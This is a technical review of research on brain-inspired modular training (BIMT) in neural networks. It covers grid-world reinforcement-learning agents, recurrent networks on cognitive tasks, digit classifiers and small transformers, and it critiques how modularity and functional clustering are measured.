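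The three games come from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In the first, the agent must reach a goal while avoiding three moving balls. In the second, it must go to the correct key. The third is the ball game in a three-dimensional grid. The agent receives the positions of objects as separate coordinates, one for each axis, rather than an image. Each action is a single step along an axis.

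Each policy was a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Soligo and colleagues trained it with BIMT's swaps and length-weighted penalty, but made the penalty grow with the logarithm of a weight's size. This penalty pushes small weights toward zero more strongly than large ones. The gradient of log(1 + |w|), for example, is 0.99 at a weight of 0.01 and 0.33 at a weight of 2, whereas the gradient of L1 is 1 at both. Large, useful weights therefore shrink less. After training, they pruned the smallest weights and fine-tuned the rest without the penalty.

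As the penalty grew stronger, the policies split into separate parts for the different axes of movement. At the point where the modules emerged, returns on the three games were 11.4%, 12.5% and 0.8% lower than without the penalty. Pruning removed about 89% to 96% of the networks' parameters.

The first version of the study, *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, January 2025), gives more detail on how consistently the split appeared. It used L1 instead of the logarithm in its penalty and 64 neurons in each hidden layer, and trained agents only on the ball game, in a four-by-four grid. With ten random seeds at each penalty strength λ, two modules began to appear in some seeds at λ = 0.0004 and appeared in every seed above 0.0014. This fits Liu's prediction that most seeds should reveal a task's structure.

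Returns fell more in this version, by 13.7% when the first modules appeared and by 20.6% when modules appeared in every seed. Returns fell in much the same way when Soligo and colleagues strengthened a plain L1 penalty, so most of the drop probably comes from sparsity. Sparsity probably also explains why the networks could be pruned so heavily. Networks trained with either penalty could lose up to 90% of their parameters without a lower return, while ordinary networks got worse once pruning went beyond 10%.

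### Finding the modules without looking

The two modules in a small network are visible in a drawing, but finding modules in larger networks requires an automatic method. The first version used the Louvain algorithm to search for a grouping with a high modularity score Q, and this split the two visible modules into smaller pieces. At λ = 0.0014 the average Q was about 0.53. Two groups can score at most 0.50, so at least some of the groupings had three or more.

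Soligo and colleagues suspect the cause is that neurons in the same layer don't connect to each other. Q compares a network with a random graph in which any two neurons can connect, including two in the same layer. A layered module is sparse by that standard, even if it has every connection its layers allow.

This can split a module. For example, a network might consist of two identical, unconnected modules, each with three successive sets of weights, where the first and last sets have equal total weight. With each module as one group, Q is 0.50. Cutting both modules through their middle set gives four groups. If the middle set holds a share s of a module's weight, the share of weight inside the groups is 1 − s and the expected share is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25, so Q is 0.75 − s. The cut therefore raises Q whenever the middle set holds less than a quarter of the module's weight. The algorithm would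 then separate the early layers from the late ones, although both halves of each module contribute to the same job.

The first version avoided this problem by using an eigenvector of the network's table of connection weights, which assigns one number to each neuron. Sorting the neurons by these numbers and splitting them at the largest gap gave two groups that matched the visible modules. However, this method works only if the researcher already knows there are two modules.

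For the final version, Soligo and colleagues extended the Louvain algorithm and judged its groups by two measures:

- **Isolation** is high when little connection weight runs between a module and the rest of the network.
- **Correlation alignment** is high when the groups found from the weights match groups of neurons whose activations rise and fall together as the agent plays.

The second measure uses information that a wiring diagram lacks. In the example above, it should discourage the cut through the middle if the early and late neurons of a module vary together.

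Correlated activity is an imperfect sign that neurons share a job. Two neurons that both receive the goal's horizontal position will tend to vary together, even if the network uses them for different things. Modules can also specialise without being able to work alone. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided layers of image classifiers into groups of neurons and rewarded the network for concentrating its activity in one group per image. When all the groups stayed active during training, they came to favour different kinds of image but depended on each other. The groups could also work separately only when training silenced all but the most active one. Disabling a group would reveal this difference, which a measure based on activity could miss.

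### What distance and swaps add

The study's ablation is the best available test of whether connection length matters because it compared the training methods at matched levels of regularization. Liu and colleagues had not clearly done this.

Length weighting and swaps both increased isolation, but they added less as the penalty grew. The sparsity explanation predicts this, because length weighting can add less when a penalty of any kind is already strong.

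However, only length weighting improved the alignment between the groups in the wiring and the groups in the activity, and its effect grew with the penalty. Sparsity alone does not explain this. Length weighting may help because a very sparse network can still route the same information in several ways, and the length penalty favours those in which neurons that work on the same inputs and outputs share a bundle.

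Neither measure depends on the neurons' positions, so a neater layout alone cannot have produced the gains. Swapping neurons could increase isolation only by changing later training.

In the first version, the two bundles were clearly visible only with both length weighting and swaps. The inputs and outputs had also changed order, so that horizontal coordinates sat on the same side as the left and right actions. Liu and colleagues had found that either technique alone gave reasonably interpretable networks on their regression problem, so how much each one helps interpretability seems to vary with the task.

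The alignment result is the strongest evidence in this study that penalizing connection length does more than an L1 penalty. But it is correlational, and the interventions that directly tested function used networks trained with the full method.

### Disabling one module at a time

Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by setting all its weights to a large negative number, then let the agent play. This reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in one network, and up and down moves by 95% in another. The agent did not fail more often when it moved along the remaining axes, but the overall return fell by roughly 40%.

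The first version reports one such experiment in enough detail to check what the surviving module could do. Soligo and colleagues replaced every weight and bias in one module with −5, ran 1,000 episodes, and then did the same with the other module.

| Result | Whole network | Left/right module disabled | Up/down module disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves left or right | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| Moves up or down | 48% | 100% | 0% |
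| Moves that ended in failure | 9% to 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Moves that reached the goal | 19% to 24% | 1% | 2% |
| Average return | 0.688 | 0.151 | 0.176 |

The actions that remain show a complete double dissociation, but this follows partly from the method. Each module includes the output neurons for its own actions. If hidden activations are never negative, as with ReLU, setting those neurons' biases and incoming weights to −5 gives the actions a score of −5 or less, regardless of what the module used to compute. The actions would disappear even if the rest of the module had no clear role. It is more informative to check whether the other module still works.

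Soligo and colleagues argue that it does, because the share of moves that end in failure stays about the same. But this is a share of moves, not episodes. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the average return is the share of episodes that reach the goal. Failures therefore rose from about 31% of episodes to between 82% and 85%, since an agent that cannot reach the goal keeps moving until it hits a ball.

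Much of that loss was unavoidable, because an agent that can only move up and down can only reach goals in its own column. Three of the 15 other cells in the grid are in that column, so with random starting positions it can reach the goal in about 20% of episodes. The two damaged agents succeeded in 15% and 18% of episodes, so they reached most of the goals they could. This is a modest achievement, since goals in the same column are never more than three steps away. By a rough estimate, an agent that moved up and down at random would succeed in 10% to 12% of episodes.

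The failure rate per move is better evidence. A blind step up or down would meet a ball about 15% of the time, because balls occupy three of the 15 other cells and a wall blocks a quarter of such steps. The damaged agents failed on only 8% of their moves. So the remaining module could still avoid the balls without the other module's neurons.

Soligo and colleagues also tried reversing the signs of a module's weights, which did less damage than disabling the module. One might expect the opposite, because reversing all the weights in a simple chain of three turns a positive output into a negative one, which could send the agent away from the goal. A plausible explanation for the smaller damage is that the agent could still move along the affected axis, though not always in the right direction, and so could reach cells that it couldn't reach with the module disabled. Activation functions also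 make the effect of reversal harder to predict, because a neuron that ReLU used to set to zero may become active when its inputs change sign.

Disabling a module shows which actions depend on it, while reversal changes how the module affects the choice between them. Both interventions push the network's activations far from their normal range. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge in the first version of their paper that changing activations directly may be more informative, since it can keep them within that range. For example, one could hold the module's neurons at their average activations, as Gao and colleagues did with sparse language models. The agent could then still move along the affected axis but would no longer respond to the module's information about that axis.

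### The axes were already separate in the input

The observations listed horizontal and vertical positions separately, and the actions followed the same axes, so the wiring could divide by axis without the network having to learn the axes. BIMT had the same advantage with the original formulas, and rotating the inputs would remove it. If the actions were instead ones such as "turn left" and "step forward", the outputs would no longer divide neatly by axis.

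*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* found in simulations that networks with separate structural parts developed specialised functions only if features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and mainly when the network had few resources. The grid games with a strong penalty meet both conditions. An earlier version of that work found that a network can have moderately high structural modularity and almost no functional modularity, so the interventions on the grid agents could have failed. Their success may not extend to tasks with less separable inputs.

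However, the ball game does not separate fully into horizontal and vertical decisions. The goal's horizontal position alone determines whether to go left or right, but avoiding a ball requires both of its coordinates. A ball in the next column blocks a step to the right only if it is also in the agent's row, so the left/right module cannot avoid balls well if it receives only horizontal positions.

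In the first version's networks, the second and third sets of weights became independent, but the first set still shared inputs between the modules. The name "horizontal module" is therefore misleading about the information the module uses, though it fairly describes what the module controls. The penalty left cross-connections at the stage where the task needs them, which suggests that it did not simply sort the inputs by axis. A stronger penalty might have removed these connections, but with more collisions as a result.

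Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with a plain sparsity penalty and no neuron positions. They scored each weight by how much its influence was concentrated on a single rule. In the deepest of three sets of hidden weights, the median score was 0.277 without a penalty and 0.883 with a strong one, while the first set stayed weakly specialised. Shared early layers and specialised later ones can therefore arise without BIMT.

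### Pong

Pong is a useful contrast because the agent's paddle moves along only one axis. Soligo and colleagues gave the agent the coordinates of both paddles and the ball, along with the ball's velocity. The policy formed a single module.

This is some evidence that the method does not split every network. It also narrows the objection about coordinates. The Pong agent also received horizontal and vertical positions as separate numbers, yet no horizontal module appeared, so separate inputs are not enough to produce separate modules. The network also needs separate decisions to make. But Pong is an easy test, because the agent only chooses between moving up, moving down and staying put, and nearly the same information is useful for all three. A more demanding control would have two groups of actions that both depend strongly on every input.

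The wiring showed that the network ignored the ball's velocity and the "stay" action but kept its connections to the opponent's position, which a researcher might not have guessed. The opponent in this version follows the ball, so its paddle gives a second, indirect indication of where the ball is. If the agent relies on this, it should play worse against an opponent that moves differently. Soligo and colleagues planned to remove these inputs to find out how much they matter. The Pong results come from one seed, without tuning, pruning or fine-tuning, and the project page describes them as preliminary.

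### What later work adds

No replication or direct extension of the study appears to have been published by December 2026. The closest later evidence comes from different methods and is mixed.

One result suggests that separating groups of neurons does not always give them distinct functions. Rossigneux and Haroun report that a baseline image classifier, trained with a penalty on weights between preset groups of neurons, lost accuracy and its groups did not take on meaningful roles. Their own method left the weights free and made the groups compete for images. With that method, classes from the same broad category used the same group about three times as often as chance would predict. The comparison with BIMT is loose, because BIMT does not fix the groups in advance. BIMT training may divide a network along a natural boundary that preset groups would cut across. Image classes also have no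 division as obvious as the one between axes of movement.

Other results suggest that functional parts can appear without a length penalty. Besides their tanh networks, Saha and colleagues trained networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and gave the neurons no positions. In these networks, 74% of neurons specialised in one of the two unrelated tasks, and disabling each set of neurons gave a double dissociation, with a score of 0.59. However, two unrelated tasks are an easier case than the agent's task of avoiding the same balls on both axes.

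It would therefore help to repeat the interventions on grid agents trained with plain L1 and pruned to the same size and return as the length-weighted agents. If disabling their best-separated groups removed one axis of movement and left the other intact, sparsity would be enough to produce the functional split. If it damaged both axes, the higher alignment that Soligo and colleagues measured with length weighting would reflect a real difference in how the networks work.

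## Whether function and location emerge together in recurrent networks

The tests on game-playing agents compared a network's wiring with its activity, without considering the neurons' positions. Anatomical modularity also requires neurons with the same function to lie close together. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues trained recurrent networks with BIMT and concluded that functional and anatomical clusters "emerge together". The trained networks do have spatial clusters, but it is less clear that producing them required the length penalty during training.

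### Twenty tasks in one network

A recurrent network receives its input in time steps. At each step, the hidden neurons combine the new input with their own activations from the previous step, which allows the network to remember. The new activations are

φ(W × previous activations + W_in × new input + biases),

where W contains the weights between hidden neurons, W_in contains the weights from the inputs, and φ is the activation function.

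The network has to learn 20 tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. It receives up to two directions, each on its own ring of 16 input neurons. Another 20 inputs indicate the current task, and one more indicates when to respond. The network answers with a direction on a ring of 16 outputs. In one task it has to point towards the stimulus, and in another the opposite way. Others require it to remember a direction during a delay or to choose the stronger of two stimuli. Many tasks share steps, so a single group of neurons could handle the same step in every task that includes it.

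The 400 hidden neurons occupy a 20-by-20 grid, and the loss is

prediction loss + λ × (sum of |weight| and |bias| over the whole network + A × sum of distance × |weight| over W).

The first sum in the brackets is a plain L1 penalty. The second applies only to connections between hidden neurons, so inputs and outputs don't influence a neuron's position. In the main experiment, A was 1 and λ was 10⁻⁵.

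The preference for short connections was mild. The distance between two neurons is the number of rows plus the number of columns between them, divided by a constant that the paper gives as 400. The largest possible distance would then be 0.095, but Liu, Khona and colleagues also report connections at a distance of 0.6, so they probably divided by 20. If so, the penalty per unit of weight is 1.05λ between neighbours and 2.9λ between opposite corners. In BIMT's experiments on formulas, the penalty on the longest connection between two layers of only four neurons was sixteen times that on a straight one.

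### Grouping neurons by task variance

To find functional groups, Liu, Khona and colleagues measured each neuron's task variance, which is how much its activation varies between the stimuli in a task. A neuron that responds the same way to every direction carries no information about direction, and its task variance is zero.

Each neuron has 20 of these variances, one for each task. Dividing them by the largest of the 20 gives a profile of which tasks the neuron is most active in. For example, a neuron with variances of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 on three tasks has the profile 1, 0.5, 0. A less active neuron with variances of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 has the same profile. Neurons with similar profiles form a functional cluster.

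About 100 of the 400 neurons remained important after training, most of them near the middle of the grid. This makes sense because the average distance to other positions is about half as long from the centre as from a corner. Weights between hidden neurons mostly fell off quickly with distance, but there was a second peak of fairly strong connections at a distance of about 0.6, or 12 grid steps. Liu, Khona and colleagues think these probably link different modules. A useful connection of that length could easily survive, since it is penalised only about 50% more than a connection between neighbours.

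### The shuffle test

In a coloured map of the network, the functional clusters look like patches. Liu, Khona and colleagues checked this with two measures. The first is the share of isolated neurons, those with no member of their own functional cluster among their eight neighbours. The second is the average cluster size, which presumably means how far a cluster's neurons spread out, since smaller values count as more modular.

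They then shuffled the important neurons 10,000 times and calculated both measures each time. The BIMT network had significantly lower values than its shuffled versions, but the networks trained with plain L1 or no penalty did not.

This is good evidence that neurons with similar functions lie close together in the BIMT network. However, the 10,000 shuffles only show that the result for a given network is unlikely to be chance, not how much the clusters vary between training runs.

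The comparison with L1 adds almost nothing. Plain L1 training doesn't use neuron positions, so the neurons in an L1 network are arranged at random. Such a network would fail the test even if it had perfectly separate functional modules, because each module's neurons would be scattered over the grid.

### Better than L1, or no worse

The abstract also states that BIMT balances performance and sparsity better than L1 or no penalty, and a companion abstract, *Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks*, repeats this. Liu, Khona and colleagues compared the methods by plotting each network's error against its sparsity. This is fairer than comparing them at the same λ because it shows each method's best error at each level of sparsity.

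The plots support the claim in only one of three experiments:

| Experiment | Functional clusters closer together than in shuffles | Balance of error and sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, neurons on a grid | Yes | Better than L1 |
| 20 tasks, neurons on a line | Yes | Similar to L1 |
| 84 harder tasks, neurons on a line | Yes | Similar to L1 |

Even in the first experiment, one of the two sparsity measures, the total length of all connections with weights above 0.01, is biased towards BIMT. BIMT trains the network to shorten connections and moves neurons to help, while the L1 network's neurons stay in random places, where connections average about 0.67 in length. Some of BIMT's advantage on this measure would probably disappear if the L1 network's neurons could move too. BIMT also did better on the other measure, the number of active neurons, which does not have this bias.

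The main text describes the findings in the other two experiments as qualitatively similar, which is true of the spatial clusters but not of the advantage over L1. For the 84 tasks, the appendix claims only that BIMT produces anatomical modularity without sacrificing performance or sparsity. All three experiments support this more modest claim.

### Tasks that need no connections between neurons

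A weakness of the 20 tasks as a test of modules is that a network can solve them even if each hidden neuron connects only to itself. In *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints*, Khona, Chandra and colleagues (2022) showed that such a network learned faster than a fully connected one and reached the same final performance.

A neuron's connection to itself can serve as a memory. Ignoring the activation function, suppose a neuron receives an input of 0.5 at one step and nothing afterwards. If its self-connection has a weight of 0, its activation is 0.5 and then 0. If the weight is 1, its activation stays at 0.5, and any later input would add to it. The trained network mostly stored inputs and added them up. Most of its self-connections had weights near 0 or near 1. Disabling the neurons with weights near 0 did not hurt performance, but disabling those with weights near 1 reduced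 it to chance on every task except two that require no memory.

This network had no connections between its neurons, yet grouping the neurons by task variance gave 12 functional clusters. Khona and colleagues traced the clusters to the inputs that indicate the task. Related tasks had similar input weights, so the same neurons responded in all of them. Such clusters are therefore weak evidence that neurons work together as a module.

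A self-connection has zero length wherever the neuron sits, so a network with only self-connections would have the same length penalty in every arrangement, and nothing would bring neurons with similar functions together. The BIMT network trained on the 20 tasks did develop patches of such neurons, so connections between neurons must have influenced where they ended up. But the tasks do not require those connections, which may contribute little to the finished network's performance. Setting them to zero while keeping the self-connections would show how much they contribute.

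The 84 tasks are a better test. Khona and colleagues made them by adding 64 harder variants to the original 20. In 24 variants, the correct direction shifts by an amount that depends on the delay's length. In the other 40, the answer must drift steadily clockwise or anticlockwise. Networks with only self-connections never got above 50% on this set, even when they were about six times as large as the original tasks required. BIMT networks trained on the 84 tasks also passed the shuffle test, which is stronger evidence than the better-known result on the grid.

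### Fixed local wiring

Khona and colleagues also tried a simpler way to keep connections short. They placed neurons on a sheet, fixed the weights between neurons more than a chosen distance apart at zero, and trained the remaining weights without a length penalty or swaps.

On the 84 tasks, a network of 2,500 neurons that could connect up to 10 grid steps apart reached 81.5% after 10,000 training steps, compared with 71% for a fully connected network of the same size and 73% for the best of four L1 networks. But when Khona and colleagues gave each neuron the same number of incoming connections from random places, the networks did almost as well as the networks limited to short connections. Most of the benefit therefore came from having few connections from the start rather than from having short ones.

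These experiments measured how well and how fast networks learn, so they do not show whether local wiring also brings neurons with similar functions together. They suggest that a performance gain under a distance constraint need not come from geometry, and the same could be true of BIMT's advantage on the grid.

### What the word "emerge" covers

BIMT directly rewards placing connected neurons close together, so it would be strange if they did not end up near each other.

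But the loss has no term for task variance, so it is a real finding that neighbours also have similar functions. It means that connections in the BIMT network tend to link neurons with similar functions. It is unclear whether the length penalty caused this, because recurrent networks can develop functional clusters on such tasks without it. In the softplus networks of Saha and colleagues, which had no neuron positions, most neurons specialised in one of two unrelated tasks. Only 30% did so in their tanh networks, so the activation function can affect how clear the clusters are.

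The shuffle test cannot show whether BIMT made the functional clusters sharper, left them unchanged or blurred them somewhat, because it takes the clusters as given and only checks where their neurons are. Liu, Khona and colleagues hope that improvements to BIMT will increase functional modularity. Two simple measurements would help: how well the task-variance profiles separate into groups, and how much of the recurrent weight lies inside those groups. Neither depends on position, so both would allow a fair comparison with L1.

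### Rearranging an L1 network

The most useful missing control is to train a network with plain L1 and then move its neurons, which would not change what the network computes. If the network then passed the shuffle test, the length penalty would not be needed during training to get that result.

Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, similarly used a computer search to rearrange the areas of the macaque cortex while keeping their connections. This shortened the total wiring by up to 32%. Areas with few connections moved to the edge, which resembles the BIMT network, where the important neurons are in the middle. At least this part of the BIMT network's brain-like appearance can therefore arise from rearrangement alone.

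*Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (2022) describes another method, which lays out the neurons of a trained network so that those with similar activity are neighbours. A layout like this would probably pass the shuffle test for any network with functional clusters, so it would not be a useful control. The control has to rearrange neurons using only the wiring, as BIMT does, so that the method does not build in a match between location and function.

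The control could go as follows:

1. Train L1 networks until they match the BIMT networks in error and number of active neurons.
2. Apply BIMT's swaps to the finished L1 networks until no swap shortens the wiring. Repeat this from many random arrangements and keep the shortest, since there is no practical way to find the best order for a large recurrent layer.
3. Run the shuffle test on the result.
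4. Scramble the neurons of a finished BIMT network and check whether the same swaps can restore its patches.

If the rearranged L1 networks had functional clusters as compact as BIMT's, then L1 networks would already have strong connections within functional groups, and BIMT would mainly make this structure visible. BIMT would still be a convenient way to draw a network, but "emerge together" would be misleading, because the functional organisation would not depend on the spatial one.

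If the wiring became much shorter but the functional clusters stayed scattered, strongly connected neurons in an L1 network would not be the ones with similar functions. This would be the best result for BIMT, because it would show that a length penalty during training aligns wiring with function. It would also agree with Soligo and colleagues' experiments on game-playing agents, in which length weighting improved the match between groups in the wiring and groups in the activity.

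The wiring might also barely get shorter. This could be because L1 networks have connections that no arrangement can make local, in which case the length penalty would have changed the network's structure and not just its layout. Or the swaps might have missed a shorter arrangement. The fourth step helps distinguish these explanations. If the swaps cannot restore the patches in a scrambled BIMT network, their failure on an L1 network is only weak evidence that no local arrangement exists.

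*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* (Beyh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of control can matter in networks with realistic brain geometry. The researchers trained networks whose 100 neurons stood for regions of the human cortex, using a penalty that encouraged weights to decrease with the distance between regions. They then tested how well each network's activity could account for brain scans of people doing a memory task, compared with random patterns.

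The networks with real positions beat the random patterns by an average of 5.5 standard deviations. Networks retrained with rearranged positions, which kept nearby neurons similar without matching the real cortex, still beat the random patterns by 3.4. A large part of the effect therefore came from having some smooth spatial arrangement. A fully random shuffle removes all such smoothness, so it is an easy baseline to beat.

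### Separate wiring without separate functions

There is good reason not to assume that connected groups will have their own functions. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, published in *Nature Communications* in January 2025, Béna and Goodman built the modules in by hand and measured how specialised they became.

Each network had two modules of 25 neurons, with every possible connection inside each module and a fraction p of the possible connections between them. Each module received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. This task seems ideal for a division of labour, because each module can identify its own digit and only needs to send the other module whether that digit is odd or even.

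For these networks, the modularity score is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which has a maximum of 0.5. Béna and Goodman found only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4. It rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. They measured it in three ways, including by disabling a module and by training a separate network to read each digit from a module's activity, and the results were similar.

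The formula helps explain why such a high score can mislead. Q is 0.4 when p is about 0.11, which leaves 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, plenty for two modules that only need to exchange one bit. With a single connection in each direction, Q is 0.498. Almost the whole range of connectivity that matters for specialisation therefore falls within a narrow band of scores, between 0.4 and 0.5.

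Specialisation was also stronger when the modules were small, and weaker when the two digits tended to be the same. When both modules saw both digits, specialisation depended most on whether one module was too small to read both. This suggests that the two parts of BIMT's penalty may have different effects. Plain L1 leaves few active neurons and connections, which should encourage specialisation, while the length term affects which neurons connect and where they sit. If so, an L1 network could have functional groups as clear as BIMT's.

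The modules' function also changed over time, with each becoming less specialised in its own digit once they began to exchange a lot of information. Task variance could hide changes like this in the BIMT network because it gives each neuron a single profile for a whole task. Wiring alone does not determine activity, since several patterns can be compatible with the same connections unless something else constrains them (*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, 2026).

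### Separate functions without separate wiring

Functional groups can form without neuron positions or a length penalty, as Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) showed in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*. They divided the neurons of a recurrent network into two equal groups in advance, then trained the network to reduce the mutual information between the groups, which is how much the activity of one reveals about the activity of the other. A second network estimated the mutual information during training.

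In one task, networks of 40 neurons had to remember two independent on/off signals. All 20 networks trained with the extra term learned the task, as did all 20 trained without it. With the term, each group of neurons tended to remember one signal. Tomoda and colleagues found that the modularity score Q averaged 0.30 for the correlations between neurons and only 0.11 for the weights, although scores from such different data are not strictly comparable.

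In half the runs, the weights did not divide clearly. In the failed run examined in detail, one group handled both signals while the other produced little more than noise. This also makes the groups nearly independent, even though they do not divide the work between them.

A second task, separating two mixed signals, showed more clearly that groups of neurons can function separately without separate wiring. Without an L2 penalty on the weights, the groups' wiring became almost completely mixed (the average Q of the weights fell from 0.088 to 0.013), but their activity remained separate (the Q of the correlations stayed at about 0.38). BIMT might be useful in such cases, since a length penalty could make a division in activity visible in the wiring. Unlike this method, BIMT also does not require the experimenter to fix the groups in advance.

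In both tasks, the activity divided before the weights did. In the networks of Beyh and colleagues, the weights began to follow the brain's geometry while accuracy on the task was still zero, then moved partly away from it as the networks learned. One method acts on activity and the other on weights, and in each case the property the method acted on directly appeared first. BIMT also acts on weights, so one might expect its spatial order to form early and its functional clusters later. Liu, Khona and colleagues measured both in trained networks, so their results show that the two coexist but not that they developed together. Recording both throughout training, in BIMT and L1 networks, would show whether the functional clusters form only after the spatial ones or form at the same time even without them.

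## Whether modules persist on images, in transformers and at larger scale

The recurrent networks had 400 hidden neurons, which is very small by current standards. Liu and colleagues also tried BIMT on two tasks closer to practical uses, recognising handwritten digits and learning from an example with a small transformer. Both networks became sparse and stayed accurate, but Liu and colleagues did not identify parts with distinct functions in either. These two tasks also have BIMT's lowest modularity scores, 0.238 and 0.161.

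### Handwritten digits

Liu and colleagues used a three-dimensional layout for images, in which each layer is a grid and each pixel sits next to the one directly below it. If the 28 rows of 28 pixels in an MNIST image were placed end to end in a single line, those two pixels would be 28 places apart. Hidden neurons and outputs could swap places, but the pixels stayed fixed.

The BIMT network classified 98.2% of test images correctly, compared with 98.5% without a penalty. This gap is no larger than the variation between seeds, so BIMT barely reduced accuracy. However, even a small network does well on this task, so much of a larger one can be pruned. In *Training Neural Networks by Optimizing Neuron Positions*, Erb, Boccato and colleagues (2025) reached 94.3% with an ordinary network that had only 14 hidden neurons.

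During training, the BIMT network lost its connections to pixels near the edge of the image, which are always zero. A weight on such a pixel never affects the output, so any penalty will shrink it, including plain L1. Connection length may therefore have had no effect on the loss of these connections.

Liu and colleagues drew each first-layer neuron's incoming weights as an image to see what the layer had learned, and ranked the neurons by the total size of those weights. They found 38 neurons with large totals. The images showed more than simple edges and resembled the middle and later features of convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition. The researchers made this comparison by eye, and it does not show whether the 38 neurons form groups.

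Most weights in the middle layer were negative and most in the last layer were positive. Liu and colleagues call this "pattern mismatching", meaning that a digit's score rises when certain patterns are absent. For example, a stroke through the centre of the image could count against a 0. They do not know why the signs became unbalanced, or whether the same thing happens in other networks.

The swaps also placed the outputs for 1 and 7 side by side, probably because the digits look alike. This is weak evidence of organisation. If ten outputs are lined up in random order, any two digits have a 20% chance of being neighbours, and several other pairs, such as 4 and 9, would have seemed just as meaningful. If similarity is the explanation, 1 and 7 probably share part of the network, because swaps bring two outputs together when they have strong connections to the same or neighbouring hidden neurons.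 That would count against a separate module for each digit.

BIMT's modularity score on this task is still more than twice that of plain L1. Local wiring could explain the difference, since hidden neurons connected to small, overlapping patches of the image would raise the score without forming separate modules.

### A transformer that learns from one example

In the transformer experiment, the network receives a number x₁, the result y₁ = w × x₁, and a new number x, and has to predict w × x without being told w. For example, if x₁ is 2 and y₁ is 3, w must be 1.5, so the answer for x = 1.2 is 1.8. Researchers call this in-context learning because the network has to infer w from its input instead of storing it in its weights during training.

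According to the main text, Liu and colleagues drew w from the range 1 to 3 and x from −1 to 1, but the preprint's appendix gives 1 to 3 as the range for x₁ and x instead. The appendix is probably right, since Liu and colleagues explain there that the range keeps x₁ away from zero. The answer is (y₁/x₁) × x, so if x₁ is 0.01, an error of 0.001 in y₁ changes the inferred w by 0.1. Limiting the range of w would not prevent this. When they drew x₁ and x from −1 to 1, the predictions were good for large x₁ and bad for x₁ near zero.

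The transformer had two blocks with one attention head each, and it represented each item in the sequence with 32 numbers. After training with BIMT, the few active neurons were easy to find in the drawing. Several neurons in the last block correlated with w, but none determined it alone. Neurons 8 and 9 together carried information about w nonlinearly, as did neurons 11 and 19.

This is less tidy than the result for the distance formula, where a single neuron tracked the intermediate quantity. It also differs from earlier research on this kind of task, which found that a weighted sum of activations was enough to read off w. BIMT may have led to a different solution, but Liu and colleagues do not report whether w could also be read off here from a weighted sum of all the active neurons.

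The network may not need to calculate w, because it could multiply y₁ by x and then divide by x₁. Neurons involved in those steps could still correlate with w, because y₁ depends on it. Disabling each pair and checking how the predictions change would help show what the pairs do, but Liu and colleagues report no such test. The task also has no obvious independent parts, because the network predicts only one number. The experiment therefore shows that BIMT can make a small transformer sparse and its active neurons easy to locate, but it is a poor test of whether BIMT produces modules.

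### What a transformer does to the method

Each block of a transformer contains an attention layer, which moves information between the items in a sequence, and a small multilayer perceptron, which processes each item. Both add their results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Liu and colleagues applied the length penalty to every trained matrix that multiplies these numbers, including those in attention. They could use the penalty unchanged but had to modify the swaps.

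An attention layer can have several heads, which work independently. A neuron can swap places only with others in its own head, although two whole heads can also trade places. A neuron therefore can't move next to a strongly connected partner if another head's neurons occupy the places around that partner. Dividing a layer of 32 neurons into four heads of eight reduces the number of possible orders from about 2.6 × 10^35 to about 6 × 10^19.

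The residual stream imposes a stricter limit. In a multilayer perceptron, the order of a layer has to suit only the weights just before and after it. In a transformer, every block reads from and adds to the same stream, so all blocks must share one order. Suppose the stream has four neurons in a line. One block combines neuron 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, the next combines 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, and a third combines 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Any one block's pairs could be placed side by side, but the three blocks together use all six possible pairs, and a line of four has only three pairs of neighbours. Deeper transformers will probably have more conflicts of this kind.

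Liu and colleagues also removed LayerNorm, which keeps activations at a steady scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. They write that LayerNorm contradicts the goal of sparsity. For example, it turns the activations 4, 0, 0, 0 into about 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, so three idle neurons become active. It also makes every output depend on every input, which would link two modules even if no weights connected them.

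LayerNorm could weaken the penalty as well. If training halves every number in the residual stream by halving the weights that write to it, LayerNorm restores the original scale. The penalty falls, but the predictions stay the same and no connections are removed. Variants that don't subtract the mean keep idle neurons at zero, but they still divide by a common scale, so this problem remains. Removing LayerNorm worked in a transformer with two blocks. Liu and colleagues leave a more principled solution to future work.

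### Training time and memory

Reports of BIMT's overhead conflict. Nainani found that the swaps raised memory use by almost half and greatly increased the training time of digit classifiers, and that the distance calculation was not the main cause of either increase. Soligo and colleagues found that the penalty caused most of the 17% increase in training time for their game-playing agents.

Differences in the networks and code could explain this. The agents had only 32 neurons in each hidden layer, and Soligo and colleagues tested swaps for the ten most important, which makes 310 trial swaps per layer. A layer of 100 neurons would need 2,970 trial swaps with the k = 30 that Liu and colleagues used for digits, and each trial would involve more weights. An agent also spends part of its training time playing, so any extra work on the network is a smaller share of the total.

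Neither figure is a good guide to large models, where swaps should take a far smaller share of the computation. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word), and a single training step can cover a million tokens. At that size, one step for a layer of 4,096 neurons with a square weight matrix on either side takes about 2 × 10^14 operations for the two matrices. A round of swaps with k = 30 would examine about 2 × 10^9 weights, counting repeats, and would happen only once every 200 steps. Even trying every possible pair of neurons would take well under 1% of the arithmetic in one step.

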